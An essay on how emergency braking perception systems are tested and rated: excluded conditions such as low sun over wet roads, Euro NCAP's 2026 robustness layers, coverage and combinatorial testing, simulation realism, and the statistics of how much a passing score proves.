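| Condition | FMVSS 127 | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
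| Road surface | Dry | Dry, with no visible moisture |
| Daylight | At least 2,000 lux | More than 2,000 lux, no strong shadows across the test area |
| Driving towards or away from the sun | Not when the sun is below 15° and within 25° of the car's axis | Not in direct sunlight |
| Rain and fog | No precipitation, and no fog, smoke or ash affecting visibility | No precipitation, and visibility above 1 km |
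| Surroundings | Nothing overhead, and no other objects within 7.4 m of the car's path | Nothing overhead, no highly reflective surfaces, and no shapes resembling the target |

Euro NCAP's sun rule is stricter in that it applies at any height of the sun, but it gives no angle, so each laboratory has to judge what counts as driving towards the sun. The protocol also keeps manhole covers and reflective studs, which drivers meet every day, away from the test path because they could cause abnormal sensor measurements.

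UN Regulation No. 152, which the European Union and many other countries apply to emergency braking in cars, also sets its required results for dry roads and for light that does not blind the sensors. Its rule for other conditions differs from that of FMVSS 127. It accepts weaker performance, but the system must not switch itself off or unreasonably change its braking strategy. It gives no figure for how much weaker the braking may be.

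### Why testers avoid sun and rain

Testers have good reasons for these rules, since a rating is fair only if every car takes the same test, and the sun makes that difficult. At 50 degrees north in late March, the setting sun sinks by almost 10 degrees an hour, so it takes about 37 minutes to go from 8 degrees above the horizon to 2. On a wet road, its reflection would meanwhile move from 10 m to 40 m ahead of the camera. A car tested at the start of this period would therefore face different glare from one tested at the end, and a passing cloud could remove the glare completely.

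Euro NCAP assessed more than 120 vehicles in 2025, and several laboratories in different countries run its tests. When the laboratories check a manufacturer's prediction, they allow a tolerance of only 2 km/h in the impact speed. If two laboratories tested in different sunlight, their results could easily differ by more than that.

Tyres grip less on a wet road, so when a car hits the target in rain, testers can't easily tell whether it detected the target late or took longer to stop. Both programmes require a track with good grip, which makes braking distances comparable. Both also limit wind speed, because wind can shake the soft targets and alter what the sensors receive.

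*Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, by Palao, Schram and other Euro NCAP staff and partners, gives similar reasons for adding new conditions only gradually. They want tests that laboratories can control and repeat at a reasonable cost, with results that are easy to interpret.

These tests are still possible. The researchers in Ohio wetted a track and aimed bright lamps at the cars, and AAA sprayed water at windscreens. But both groups were investigating a few cars, and neither had to produce a ranking that a manufacturer could dispute.

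The test rules exclude the conditions in which sensor physics predicts the most trouble. A manufacturer that wants a good rating has more reason to improve its system for the tested conditions than for the others. As Palao and colleagues acknowledge, a system tuned to a narrow set of tests can score highly and still perform worse when the scene changes slightly.

Euro NCAP's laboratories tested four cars on modified versions of a standard test in which an adult runs across the road. In some runs they added a parked car, traffic cones or another object that partly hid the pedestrian. In others they changed the dummy's clothing or the way it moved. Some systems with high scores in the standard test braked much less effectively after such a change. Four cars are too few to show how common this is, but the results show that a good score in the standard test may not carry over to a slightly different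 scene.

### What the robustness layers add

In 2026 Euro NCAP added *robustness layers*, controlled departures from the standard test conditions. Euro NCAP awards up to 60 points for avoiding frontal collisions. Of these, 48 are for the Standard Range, the basic combinations of speed and impact position. Another 6 are for the Extended Range, which covers more difficult combinations, and the last 6 are for the robustness layers.

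The layers fall into two groups. Decision and control layers change how the car or the target moves, while perception layers change what the sensors receive. Euro NCAP checks them in different ways:

| Layer | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Driver input | A person steers in place of a robot | Track test |
| Target speed, acceleration, starting position or heading | The stopped car stands at an angle | Track test |
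| Night, headlamp glare, clutter or obstruction | A street light stands near the pedestrian's path | Usually the manufacturer's data; Euro NCAP may ask for a track test |
| Sun glare | The sun is low | Manufacturer's data |
| Adverse weather | Rain, fog, dirt or ice | Manufacturer's data |
| Target type or appearance | A truck replaces the car, or the target has a different colour | Manufacturer's data |

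The track tests give manufacturers a reason to make honest predictions. Before testing, a manufacturer predicts how well its car will do at each combination of speed and impact position. For each scenario, Euro NCAP randomly picks three to five of the Standard Range combinations and one decision and control layer to add. If the car does worse than predicted with the layer, it loses that layer for the scenario, and the laboratory repeats the test without it. If a layer fails in two scenarios with the same kind of road user, such as pedestrians, it counts as failed in all scenarios with that kind of road user.

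A car can lose more points for wrong predictions on the basic tests. If the manufacturer gives predictions without supporting evidence and the laboratory runs three tests, a car that passes two keeps 67 per cent of its Standard Range points for that scenario. A car that passes only one loses all of them.

The random selection never includes sun glare or weather. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) describes track layouts with poles, bins, parked bicycles and hidden pedestrians, but none with a low sun, rain or a wet road. It does include headlamp glare, in a test where a pedestrian crosses at night in front of a stationary oncoming car with its low beams on. Laboratories can place a headlamp in the same position every time, which they cannot do with the sun.

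The sun glare and adverse weather layers are also worth few points. The protocol divides the robustness points for each scenario equally among the layers that apply to it. For a stopped car ahead, eight layers share 0.15 points, so sun glare is worth about 0.02 points. Across all scenarios, sun glare and adverse weather are each worth about 0.75 of the 60 points. A manufacturer that claimed neither could still earn about 58.5 points, or 97.5 per cent.

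### The evidence for sun glare and weather

To earn these points, a manufacturer fills in Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026), marking which road users its system can detect and classify under each layer and describing how it tested this. For each road user it marks, it supplies at least three video clips of 3 to 5 seconds, with a short description.

For sun glare, a manufacturer that claims its system detects cars, motorcycles, bicycles and pedestrians needs 12 clips, three for each type of road user, totaling 36 to 60 seconds. The clips can show that the system sometimes detects these road users in glare, but not how often. If a detector found only half of all vehicles in low sun, its manufacturer would need about six encounters on average to collect three good clips, and a fleet of test cars would probably have that many within days.

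The form also has fields for more informative figures, including the detection rate, classification accuracy and the false braking rate. But it has only one field for each combination of figure and data collection method, so a manufacturer does not have to report separate figures for sun glare. Suppose low sun makes up 1 per cent of the data, and the system detects 50 per cent of road users in those conditions and 99.5 per cent in all others. The overall detection rate would be 99.0 per cent, which gives little sign of a problem.

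Manufacturers also state how much of their driving took place by day and night, under clear and cloudy skies, and on dry, wet and snowy roads. The form has no field for the height or direction of the sun. It labels the glare layer "high intensity sunlight", while the protocol describes a low sun, and neither gives an angle. The form also has no field for the distance at which the system first detects a road user, although that distance can determine whether the car has room to stop.

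The form has no pass mark. Manufacturers may leave fields empty if the information is unavailable or commercially sensitive, in which case Euro NCAP welcomes other evidence. Euro NCAP accepts some loss of performance if the manufacturer can explain it and the function does not become completely unavailable. In the running example, the AEB system stays switched on throughout, so checking whether it is available would not reveal the failure.

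Manufacturers must also declare that the car follows the same strategy for avoiding collisions in the situations shown in the clips as in the standard tests. A car that detected a pedestrian in glare but was programmed to brake less in that situation would not meet the declaration. However, no laboratory checks the declaration on a track.

Euro NCAP says the form is meant to assess whether the manufacturer has made reasonable efforts to validate the system in these conditions, and does not present it as a performance test. This is more than manufacturers had to show for the earlier ratings, and one with no recordings of low sun would have to collect some. But the form covers glare and weather in separate sections, so the evidence need not include low sun over a wet road.

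Palao and colleagues describe plans for 2029 and later to assess whole ranges of speeds and positions, add effects of light and weather, and use more simulation and real-world testing. Simulated glare would have to match each car's lens and windscreen.

### The IDIADA experiment

*Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, by Perez, Aparicio and colleagues, reports track measurements of how much the layers affect the sensors themselves. Researchers at the Spanish testing company Applus+ IDIADA and a co-author from Euro NCAP fitted one camera and one long-range radar to a saloon. Both sensors were automotive grade, and the camera had its own detection software.

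Robots drove the car towards a car-shaped target while satellite positioning recorded both their positions to within 2 cm. The researchers compared each sensor's output with these recordings, counting how often the sensor reported the target at each distance and measuring how far the reported position and speed were from the true values. They then repeated the runs with changes in the target's speed, acceleration, starting position and heading, with other objects nearby, and in darkness.

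Darkness had by far the largest effect. The camera detected the target much less often at night and made larger errors in estimating its distance and speed. When the target stood at an angle, the camera detected it less often at 100 to 150 m and misjudged its distance at closer range. The other layers had no significant effect on the camera's performance.

The layers hardly affected the radar, although it misjudged the sideways position of a target at an angle. In most tests with a car crossing from the side, neither sensor detected the car early enough for the researchers to judge the layer's effect. The camera had a narrow field of view, and the car carrying the sensors had no corner radars.

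Perez and colleagues conclude that manufacturers can mostly meet the new requirements by adjusting the control software, without buying more accurate sensors. This conclusion is plausible for small changes in the target's movement, which barely affected the sensors. It is harder to reconcile with the fact that the camera performed worse at night, unless the radar compensates. The researchers expect combining data from the sensors to help, but they measured each sensor separately.

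The conclusion also cannot cover sun glare, rain or fog, because the experiment left out every layer that Euro NCAP assesses only through field data. Based on earlier studies, the researchers expect these layers to affect perception significantly. They also did not vary the type or appearance of the target. Detectors learn from real cars and people, but test tracks use artificial ones with standard reflective properties. If a detector missed a target in an unusual colour, it would be unclear whether it would also miss a real car in that colour.

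The same doubt applies to the reflective strips that kept two cars from braking for a dummy, because the detector might respond differently to a real person wearing them. Testers cannot send real people into the path of a car to find out, so recordings from public roads are better evidence of how appearance affects detection. The weakness of Euro NCAP's approach is that the manufacturer selects the recordings.

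### What manufacturers test on their own

Manufacturers can reply that official tests are only a minimum and that they test far more themselves. The reply has merit. No car maker could develop a working detector from a few dozen track runs, and Euro NCAP lists five kinds of testing that manufacturers may report:

- Drives to collect training data, aimed at conditions such as bad weather or unusual road users.
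- Long-term studies of a few vehicles in normal use, with equipment that records what the system and the driver do.
- Large campaigns in which test drivers cover different roads and weather.
- Data from customers' cars after the system goes on sale.
- Track tests of situations that are rare or too dangerous on public roads.

A manufacturer that does all of this will probably have recorded thousands of encounters in low sun. It may know its detection rate in glare and have improved the detector or added a radar as a result. Glare's absence from the official tests is therefore not evidence that the manufacturer never tested for it.

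An outsider usually cannot find out whether a company has tested its system enough with the sun low and ahead. The list of test methods doesn't show how much testing any particular company does. An independent engineer would need to know how many separate encounters the company recorded in those conditions, how many of them were on wet roads, and how often the system missed something. Euro NCAP's form does not require these figures.

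Preliminary results from NHTSA's independent tests are indirect evidence that manufacturers' own testing has not yet produced reliable braking at high speeds and in the dark, although both are well-known problems that engineers can reproduce on a track. A company may have missed the weakness, or it may have found it and decided to sell the car anyway, since the driver remains responsible and the American deadline is years away. Either way, extensive private testing does not guarantee good performance, even in conditions that are easier to test than a low sun.

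Buyers cannot use the ratings to compare how well cars handle sun glare, because two cars can both receive every available point for it even if one detects nearly all vehicles against a low sun and the other misses many.

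## Why a test suite cannot cover every combination of conditions

The official tests leave out low sun and wet roads, but a manufacturer can add both to its own tests. The second premise requires those tests to include the conditions that matter, and whether they do depends on which conditions the engineers listed and which combinations they tried.

### Three meanings of "unanticipated"

After a crash like the one in the running example, a manufacturer may say that nobody anticipated the conditions, which could mean any of three things.

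The engineers may have known about low sun over a wet road but left it out of the tests, as the official rules do. The company could have tested this *excluded condition* or disabled the function when it occurred.

Engineers may have tested a detector in low sun on dry roads, on wet roads under cloud, and with reflective objects at noon, and it passed every time. If it later fails when low sun, a wet road and a reflective object occur together, the failure comes from an *untested combination*. Each condition was already on the engineers' list, so a better way of choosing tests might have found the problem.

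It may also never have occurred to anyone that a bright reflection beside a vehicle could matter. Nobody can plan a test for an *unlisted condition* like this until someone discovers it through analysis, recordings or an accident.

A company can compare its tests with its own list of conditions to find the conditions it excluded and the combinations it did not test, but this does not reveal conditions missing from the list.

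### Coverage of the operational design domain

Developers usually derive the list from the operational design domain (ODD). A common format for an ODD is the six-layer model from the PEGASUS research project. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) gives the layers as road geometry, road furniture and rules, temporary modifications, moving objects, environmental conditions, and digital information. The paper combines the ODD with 21 driving behaviours, such as emergency braking, to produce families of test scenarios.

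Within each layer, engineers name factors and divide each factor into levels. The height of the sun might have five levels: below the horizon, 0 to 5 degrees, 5 to 15, 15 to 45, and above 45. *WM-Cov* (2026), which proposes coverage measures for simulated driving, in effect uses this formula for a single factor:

coverage = levels that occur in at least one test ÷ levels in the list

Testing four of the five heights therefore gives a score of 80 per cent. The same formula applies to pairs of levels from different factors, and *WM-Cov* is the weighted average of the two results. With equal weights, a suite that contains every individual level but only 60 per cent of the pairs also scores 80 per cent.

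A coverage score of 100 per cent means only that everything on the list has occurred at least once. In *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues describe a ten-factor model they built at Bosch for a pedestrian crossing at an intersection. Its factors include the time of day, the street condition, rain, and reflections and shadows on the road. The model has an "evening" level and a "wet" level, but no factor for the height or direction of the sun. A test suite could therefore score 100 per cent even if the car faced away from the sun in every evening scene.

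Developers can also measure the coverage of recorded drives if they know the conditions in each recording. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) notes that some parts of an ODD are less accessible in datasets than others, and considers adding weather records and map data from outside sources. Software can calculate the sun's position from the time and place, but a weather record may not show whether a stretch of road was still wet. According to the survey *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), few datasets explicitly document glare or reflections from wet roads. If a dataset doesn't document these conditions, a company relying on it cannot count how often they occur in it.

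More driving covers new situations slowly because common ones keep recurring. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) simulated 1,104 hours of driving and divided it into 113,767 segments. In a simplified version of its classification, each of the three most common classes appeared about 11,000 times. In the full version, 3,702 classes never appeared.

### Pairs, triples and the full set

An operational design domain (ODD) with ten factors at five levels each has 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations of conditions. Testing each combination once on a track, at ten minutes per test, would take about 186 years without a break.

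*Combinatorial testing* reduces the work by covering every combination of a few factors, usually two or three. With *n* factors of *v* levels each, NIST, the US standards institute, gives the number of combinations of *t* levels as

*vᵗ* × *n*! ÷ (*t*! × (*n* − *t*)!)

Ten factors with five values each give 25 × 45 = 1,125 possible pairs of values and 125 × 120 = 15,000 possible triples. A single test includes 45 of those pairs and 120 of those triples.

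| The suite contains every | Number of them | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Single level | 50 | 5 |
| Pair of levels | 1,125 | 38 are enough |
| Triple of levels | 15,000 | At least 125 |
| Complete combination | 9,765,625 | 9,765,625 |

The figure of 38 comes from *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (2010), in which Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues found a set of 38 tests that covers every pair of levels from any two of twelve five-level factors. Removing two factors leaves a set that does the same for ten.

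These 38 tests contain at most 38 × 120 = 4,560 different triples, or 30 per cent of the 15,000. At least 70 per cent of the triples are missing from a suite with perfect pairwise coverage. A low sun, a wet road and a reflective object together are one triple, and three tests are enough to cover all its pairs without ever producing it:

| Test | Sun | Road | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Wet | Not reflective |
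| 2 | Low | Dry | Reflective |
| 3 | High | Wet | Reflective |

In the Bosch model, most factors have only two or three levels, so there are 11,520 complete combinations. Gladisch and colleagues needed 21 tests to cover all pairs, 73 for all triples and 210 for all groups of four. Eight existing scenarios covered 175 of the 321 possible pairs.

The paper also compares systematic selection with random selection, which stands in for driving around without a plan. On average, 21 random tests missed about 28 pairs and 50 missed about three. Covering every pair usually took 100 random tests. Real driving would probably do worse, because some conditions, such as an icy street, are much rarer than others.

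Covering a newly discovered factor can take few extra tests. The Bosch team had 420 tests covering every pair of values in a model of roads and lanes, and then added road friction with four levels. This quadrupled the number of complete combinations to about 7.4 trillion. But even if all 420 existing tests had used normal friction, 63 more were enough to restore full pairwise coverage.

### The assumption that few factors interact

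Covering pairs or triples is enough only if failures depend on no more than two or three factors. The evidence on how many factors failures depend on comes from ordinary software. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two factors caused most of the failures in its studies, and progressively fewer failures needed three or more. NIST has seen none that involved more than six, so it recommends covering all groups of four to six factors. Doing so found every known fault in several studies, but NIST acknowledges that it does not guarantee finding every defect.

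It is uncertain how far this applies to a detector. In NIST's example, a software fault appears only when an altitude is zero and a volume is below 2.2. A program contains a limited number of such conditions, and each usually involves few variables. A neural network has no such list, and its score for a vehicle can depend on the whole image.

The physics also suggests that failures can depend on larger groups of conditions. The failure in the running example needs a low sun, a car driving towards it, a wet road, a stopped vehicle and a particular position of that vehicle beside the reflection. If each is a separate factor with five levels, developers need at least 5⁵ = 3,125 tests to be sure of including the combination. They can run that many in a simulator, but could hardly do so on a proving ground for every software version.

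However, many perception failures are simpler. Darkness alone made the camera in the IDIADA experiment much worse, and reflective strips at night kept two cars from braking. A suite that covers all pairs of conditions would catch failures like these, if somebody had listed the strips as a condition. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) recommends combinatorial tests for detectors as a supplement to other techniques, such as random sampling, because a fault may depend on more factors than the suite combines.

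Testers must also first divide continuous factors, such as the sun's angle, into a finite set of values, according to *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022). If "low sun" means anything below 15 degrees, a test at 8 degrees covers the whole range, even though the sun's reflection in a wet road is in a different place at 2 degrees. Narrower ranges would separate the two cases, but the number of tests needed to cover every three-way combination grows roughly with the cube of the number of ranges per factor. Passing one test in each range also doesn't show how often the detector would fail there.

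### Finding triggering conditions

#### Expert analysis

Experts can look for conditions that cause perception failures by working systematically from how sensors function, as the Japanese framework does with its perception disturbances. Some use an *ontology*, a structured list of things, their properties and the relations between them. *An Ontology-based Method to Identify Triggering Conditions for Perception Insufficiency* (Xing, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applied one to a self-driving road sweeper at Tongji University in Shanghai. The sweeper's camera recognised pedestrians and cyclists, and its two lidars detected other obstacles. It was meant to stop and wait for pedestrians but drive around obstacles.

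1. The researchers listed what could disturb the sweeper's perception. They included objects it must react to, such as pedestrians, things it should ignore, such as leaves, and conditions such as rain and light. They gave each one properties, such as colour, material and shape.

2. They divided perception into stages. For lidar, these run from sending out the laser pulse to recognising the object.

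3. They paired each property with each stage and assumed the worst plausible value. An object made of very dark material, for instance, weakens the lidar's echo.

4. They rated each resulting condition for how likely and how critical it was, on four levels each.

Seven sources of disturbance yielded 87 possible triggering conditions. The team chose 20 typical ones, combined them with hazardous situations and tested them on a campus road:

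| Result | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Near collision, prevented by the safety driver | 2 |
| Risky behaviour after a wrong classification | 6 |
| Hesitant braking for a pedestrian | 5 |
| Unintended behaviour without a hazard | 2 |
| No effect | 5 |

One of the six conditions in the second row was strong sunlight behind a pedestrian at nightfall. The camera did not recognise the pedestrian and the lidar detected a stationary obstacle, so the sweeper tried to drive around the person instead of waiting.

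The method found real weaknesses in this vehicle. But the researchers did not choose the 20 conditions at random, so the fact that 15 were effective does not mean that three-quarters of the 87 would be. None of the 20 combined a low sun with a wet road, although Xing and colleagues mention sunlight reflected off a rain-covered road as a case where several relations act together. They also acknowledge that descriptions like "strong sunlight" need numbers before anyone can build an exact test from them. An ontology also contains only the properties and relations that its makers thought of.

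#### Mining recorded drives

Recordings can reveal causes of failure that experts missed. Adee (2023), in *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, a thesis written with Bosch, combines expert judgment with recordings to analyse a lidar system that detects vehicles. Experts first draw a network of suspected causes of missed vehicles, such as reflections, weather and objects that block the view. Labelled recordings then supply the probabilities, and a statistical test picks out scenes that may indicate a missing cause. In the case study, this process identified traffic density as a new triggering condition, which Adee added to the network before repeating the analysis.

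Searching for combinations of conditions where a detector performs poorly requires labels for the conditions in each image, and most recordings lack them. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* describes a workflow in which large pretrained models add these labels, and a search then looks for combinations with unusually many errors. The automatic labels can be wrong, so the workflow includes a correction for labeling errors. People still choose in advance which properties to label.

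Mining also requires that the recordings contain the condition, preferably many times, and Adee lists rare events as one of the approach's limits. The thesis concludes that engineers can never fully rule out conditions they don't know about when vehicles operate in open surroundings.

#### Search and language models

Simulation lets developers test rare scenes without waiting for them to occur. A search algorithm changes a scenario step by step and keeps the changes that bring the vehicle closer to failure. Recent methods use language models to propose the scenarios. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes a method that runs on a laptop.

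One language model receives a description of the system, its surroundings and its safety requirements, and drafts four scenarios at a time. A different model criticises the drafts, and the first revises them. The researchers used two models because a single model tended to approve its own work. A program checks each scenario's format, then a simulator runs it. If the vehicle crashes often or completes too little of its task, the first model writes variations on that scenario. Otherwise, the model receives a short history of recent scenarios and must write a different one.

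Hodge and colleagues report that using a language model to write test scenarios finds more edge cases and hazards than baseline methods. They tested a simulated robot that visits numbered tiles in a round room while avoiding obstacles, so the result provides little evidence about glare. The language model has to write each scenario in a fixed format, which covers only the positions and sizes of obstacles and the layout of the tiles. It can find a dangerous arrangement that no person had considered, but it could add a wet floor only if somebody first extended the format and the simulator.

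*Generative world models* are less restricted because they can produce scenes that nobody has modelled by hand. These networks learn from recordings to generate what the sensors would receive next, and they respond to what the vehicle does. Some of the scenes may be physically impossible, so *WM-Cov* records whether the outcome of each simulated run is admissible as test evidence. Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues also propose using generated images to fill known gaps in a dataset. However, a model trained on recordings with few scenes of a low sun over a wet road has little to learn from when generating more of them, which is the same problem the detector has.

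### Whether simulated glare disturbs a detector as real glare does

All these uses of simulation assume that a detector reacts to a simulated scene roughly as it would to the real one. Developers interviewed for the study *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) said that simulators get materials and reflections wrong, among other things. They thought a simulator good enough for testing a planner might be unsuitable for testing perception. Newer techniques that rebuild a scene from recorded images produce more realistic scenes but still have difficulty with reflections.

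Simulation can make a detector look better or worse than it is. If the simulated glare is too weak, the detector passes a test that it would fail in real glare. If the simulator draws an effect unnaturally, the detector may fail because of the drawing, as may have happened with the artificial rain in Pettersen and Zhu's experiment.

Engineers can check a simulator at the level of the sensor. To reproduce the glare inside a particular lidar, *VisionSIM* measured how far light spread from one pixel to others. The lidar's laser was switched off, and an infrared torch of the same wavelength was shone through a small opening so that the light fell on a single pixel. The measurement was repeated at 49 positions, and the values between them were interpolated. *VisionSIM* then compared simulated distance images with real ones as each effect was added to the model.

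In one study, the average error depended on which part of the image was included, because a tarpaulin in the background was hard to model. An average can also hide errors caused by glare. If glare moves 1 per cent of the points by 3 m and the simulator leaves it out but gets everything else right, the root-mean-square error is only √(0.01 × 3²) = 0.3 m. That may look acceptable, but the misplaced points could all lie on a stopped vehicle.

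A more direct check is to run the same detector on matched real and simulated scenes. Suppose engineers record 100 encounters with stopped vehicles in low sun and rebuild each one in the simulator. The detector misses 20 vehicles in the real images and 20 in the simulated ones, but only four encounters appear in both groups, which is the number expected by chance (100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4). The simulator matches the real miss rate for this set without reproducing the causes of the misses, so engineers could not rely on it to predict the effect of a different lens or a lower sun.

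*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a review, finds that existing studies do not establish that a more detailed simulator always leads to more reliable conclusions. It proposes checking whether simulated and physical tests support the same engineering decision, such as which of two software versions to choose, with independent physical measurements as the reference. For glare, someone therefore has to record real encounters in low sun with the car's own camera and windscreen, which is part of the work that simulation was supposed to save. Once the simulator has passed such a check, engineers can use it for many similar scenes, but a match with the sun 8 degrees above the horizon on a dry road is weak evidence of a match at 2 degrees on a wet one.

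### Estimating the chance of something new

Developers can estimate how often they will meet a condition that is not on their list, even though they cannot say in advance what it will be. The method is named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. According to *STADS* (2018), which applies it to software testing, Turing developed it while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War.

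Suppose a test fleet has recorded 100 independent cases in which the detector missed a vehicle, and engineers have sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Heavy rain | 38 |
| Low sun | 27 |
| Darkness | 21 |
| Spray from a truck | 8 |
| Six other causes, one case each | 6 |

The estimated chance that the next missed vehicle will have a cause not yet on the list is

causes seen exactly once ÷ number of cases = 6 ÷ 100 = 6 per cent

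The reason is that if each case were removed in turn, only the six single cases would be new to someone who had seen just the other 99. The estimate is slightly too high on average because it describes what remains unseen after 99 cases, and the engineers have 100.

The 6 per cent is a share of missed vehicles, so it does not mean that 6 per cent of drives will involve a new kind of failure. It also does not show what the new cause will be or how dangerous it will be.

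The estimate depends heavily on how finely the engineers divide the causes. If they counted every combination of ten factors as a separate cause, almost every case would be unique and the estimate would be near 100 per cent. If they used only "weather" and "light", it could be zero. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows this effect in data from body-worn motion sensors. Dividing the data by activity gave 14 states, adding the sensor's tilt gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. With each step, a larger share of the data fell into states with few examples. Engineers should therefore decide on the categories before they look at the count, and base them on differences that affect the detector.

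The cases must also be independent. If the fleet saved ten frames from each encounter and the engineers counted each frame as a separate case, no cause would appear exactly once and the estimate would fall to zero, even though the engineers had learned nothing new.

The test drives must also resemble later use. A fleet that drives in Arizona in summer can reach a very low estimate and still meet new conditions in its first Norwegian winter. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) shows how to correct for a known difference between testing and use by weighting the cases. If low sun makes up 20 per cent of the test drives but 1 per cent of customers' driving, each new failure in low sun counts as 0.01 ÷ 0.20 = 0.05 of a failure. The company must know both shares to make this correction.

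If developers check an ordinary estimate repeatedly and stop testing as soon as it looks good, the estimate will be too optimistic. Li and colleagues provide an upper limit that remains valid however often developers check. When they tested their method on recorded sessions of AI systems that write software, it took 3,045 sessions on average to establish that the chance of a new type of failure in the next session was below 10 per cent. The number for a car would be different, but a manufacturer would want a much lower limit for its brakes and would need correspondingly more driving.

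Their guarantee also assumes that the chance of something new only falls as testers see more failures. This holds for one fixed version of the software, so a manufacturer that retrains its detector cannot simply apply the old estimate to the new version.

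## How much a passing score proves

The manufacturer's third premise was that its scores rest on enough independent cases in each condition. High recall on a large test set can be weak evidence about a particular condition. The set may contain very few vehicles in front of a low sun, for example, and those few may all come from one afternoon.

### What an average hides

Suppose a manufacturer requires recall of at least 99 per cent. Its test set has 100,000 frames with one vehicle in each, and 0.2 per cent of the frames show a low sun over a wet road.

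| Frames | Number | Recall | Vehicles missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun, wet road | 200 | 60% | 80 |
| All others | 99,800 | 99.5% | 499 |
| Pooled | 100,000 | 99.4% | 579 |

The pooled score is the average of the two recalls, weighted by their shares of the frames:

0.998 × 99.5% + 0.002 × 60% = 99.4%

The detector passes, although it misses two in five vehicles when the sun is low and the road is wet. It would pass even if it missed all 200 vehicles in those conditions, because the pooled score would still be 99.3 per cent. A test set ten times as large with the same mix of conditions would give the same result.

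The pooled score also applies only to that mix of conditions. Where low sun over wet roads makes up 5 per cent of winter driving, the same detector would have a recall of 97.5 per cent and fail the gate. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) shows that a detector that passes in each condition separately will pass in any mix of them, as long as every frame belongs to exactly one condition and the frames within each condition resemble those the car meets in use.

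To score each condition separately, testers need each frame labeled with its condition. These labels are often crude. The public driving dataset nuScenes consists of scenes about 20 seconds long, each with a short text description. Patel and Jung counted a scene as rainy if its description contained the word "rain". That label doesn't indicate how heavy the rain was or distinguish falling rain from a wet road, and some "clear" scenes may show roads still wet from an earlier shower. A score for low sun over wet roads would need labels for the sun's height and direction and for the state of the road.

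Each separate score is also based on fewer cases. The 60 per cent in the table comes from 200 frames, so the manufacturer has to ask how many cases are enough.

### Counting trials without a failure

Suppose that a detector misses a share *p* of the vehicles in some condition, and that each encounter is independent of the others. The chance that it finds one vehicle is 1 − *p*, so the chance that it finds *n* vehicles in a row is

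(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A detector that misses 1 per cent of vehicles finds 100 in a row 37 per cent of the time, so a clean run of 100 proves little. Testers usually want a run so long that a detector this bad would complete it no more than 5 per cent of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln (1 − *p*)

For *p* = 1 per cent the answer is 298.1, so the test needs 299 encounters without a miss. When *p* is small, the formula is close to 3 ÷ *p*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Every miss during the test raises the number:

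| To show a miss rate below | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,300 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 47,400 | about 63,000 |

Engineers say that such a test shows the limit "at 95 per cent confidence", meaning that a detector at or above the limit would pass at most one time in 20. The phrase does not mean that the detector has a 95 per cent chance of being good enough.

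Good detectors also often fail the test. One that misses 0.5 per cent of vehicles, half the permitted rate, finds 299 in a row only 22 per cent of the time. To pass 95 per cent of the time, a detector can miss no more than about one vehicle in 5,800. A manufacturer that expects a few misses would do better to plan a longer test that allows for them.

Collecting enough examples of a rare condition can take a lot of driving. If test cars come up behind a stopped vehicle twice an hour, and 0.2 per cent of these encounters happen in low sun on a wet road, recording 299 of these rare encounters takes about 75,000 hours. A team can shorten this by sending its cars out on wet afternoons. As Patel and Jung note, recording a rare condition more often than it occurs in normal driving changes the pooled score, but it supplies the cases needed to score that condition separately.

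### Frames from one drive

The formula requires the number of independent encounters, but test reports often give the number of frames. A camera that takes ten frames a second records 50 during a five-second approach to a stopped vehicle. All 50 show the same vehicle, sun and reflection, so a detector that finds the vehicle in one frame will probably find it in the next.

Suppose a test contains 300 frames from six encounters, and the detector finds the vehicle in all of them. If the frames were independent, this would show a miss rate below 1 per cent. But if all the frames of an encounter succeed or fail together, the test has only six trials. A detector that fails in one encounter out of five would still pass all six 26 per cent of the time.

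Most real recordings lie between these extremes. A standard estimate of how many independent frames a set is worth is

*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

where *n* is the number of frames, *m* the number from each encounter, and *r* the correlation between results from the same encounter. With *r* = 0.1, the 300 frames are worth about 51 independent ones. With *r* = 0.8, they are worth about seven.

Dependence is also a problem when developers divide frames at random between training and testing. Two frames taken half a second apart are nearly the same picture, so the detector may be tested on near-copies of its training frames. ISO/PAS 8800 lists this as a lack of independence. Developers can avoid it by putting each recorded sequence entirely in either training or testing, although sequences from one day may still share weather.

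### A threshold carried into rain

Patel and Jung measured how much the choice between frames and sequences matters. They trained one lidar detector on nuScenes and one on KITTI, another public driving dataset. Each detector consisted of four copies of the PointPillars network, trained from different random seeds. The detector kept a detection of a car only if at least three of its four copies found it.

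It then calculated two measures of each detection's uncertainty. One rose when the copies disagreed about the car's position and size, and the other rose when they were less confident that a car was there. The software rejected any detection whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold. The aim was for no more than 1 per cent of the accepted detections to be wrong, on average over the frames. The researchers also fixed two stricter limits in advance, along with looser ones of 5 and 10 per cent for exploration.

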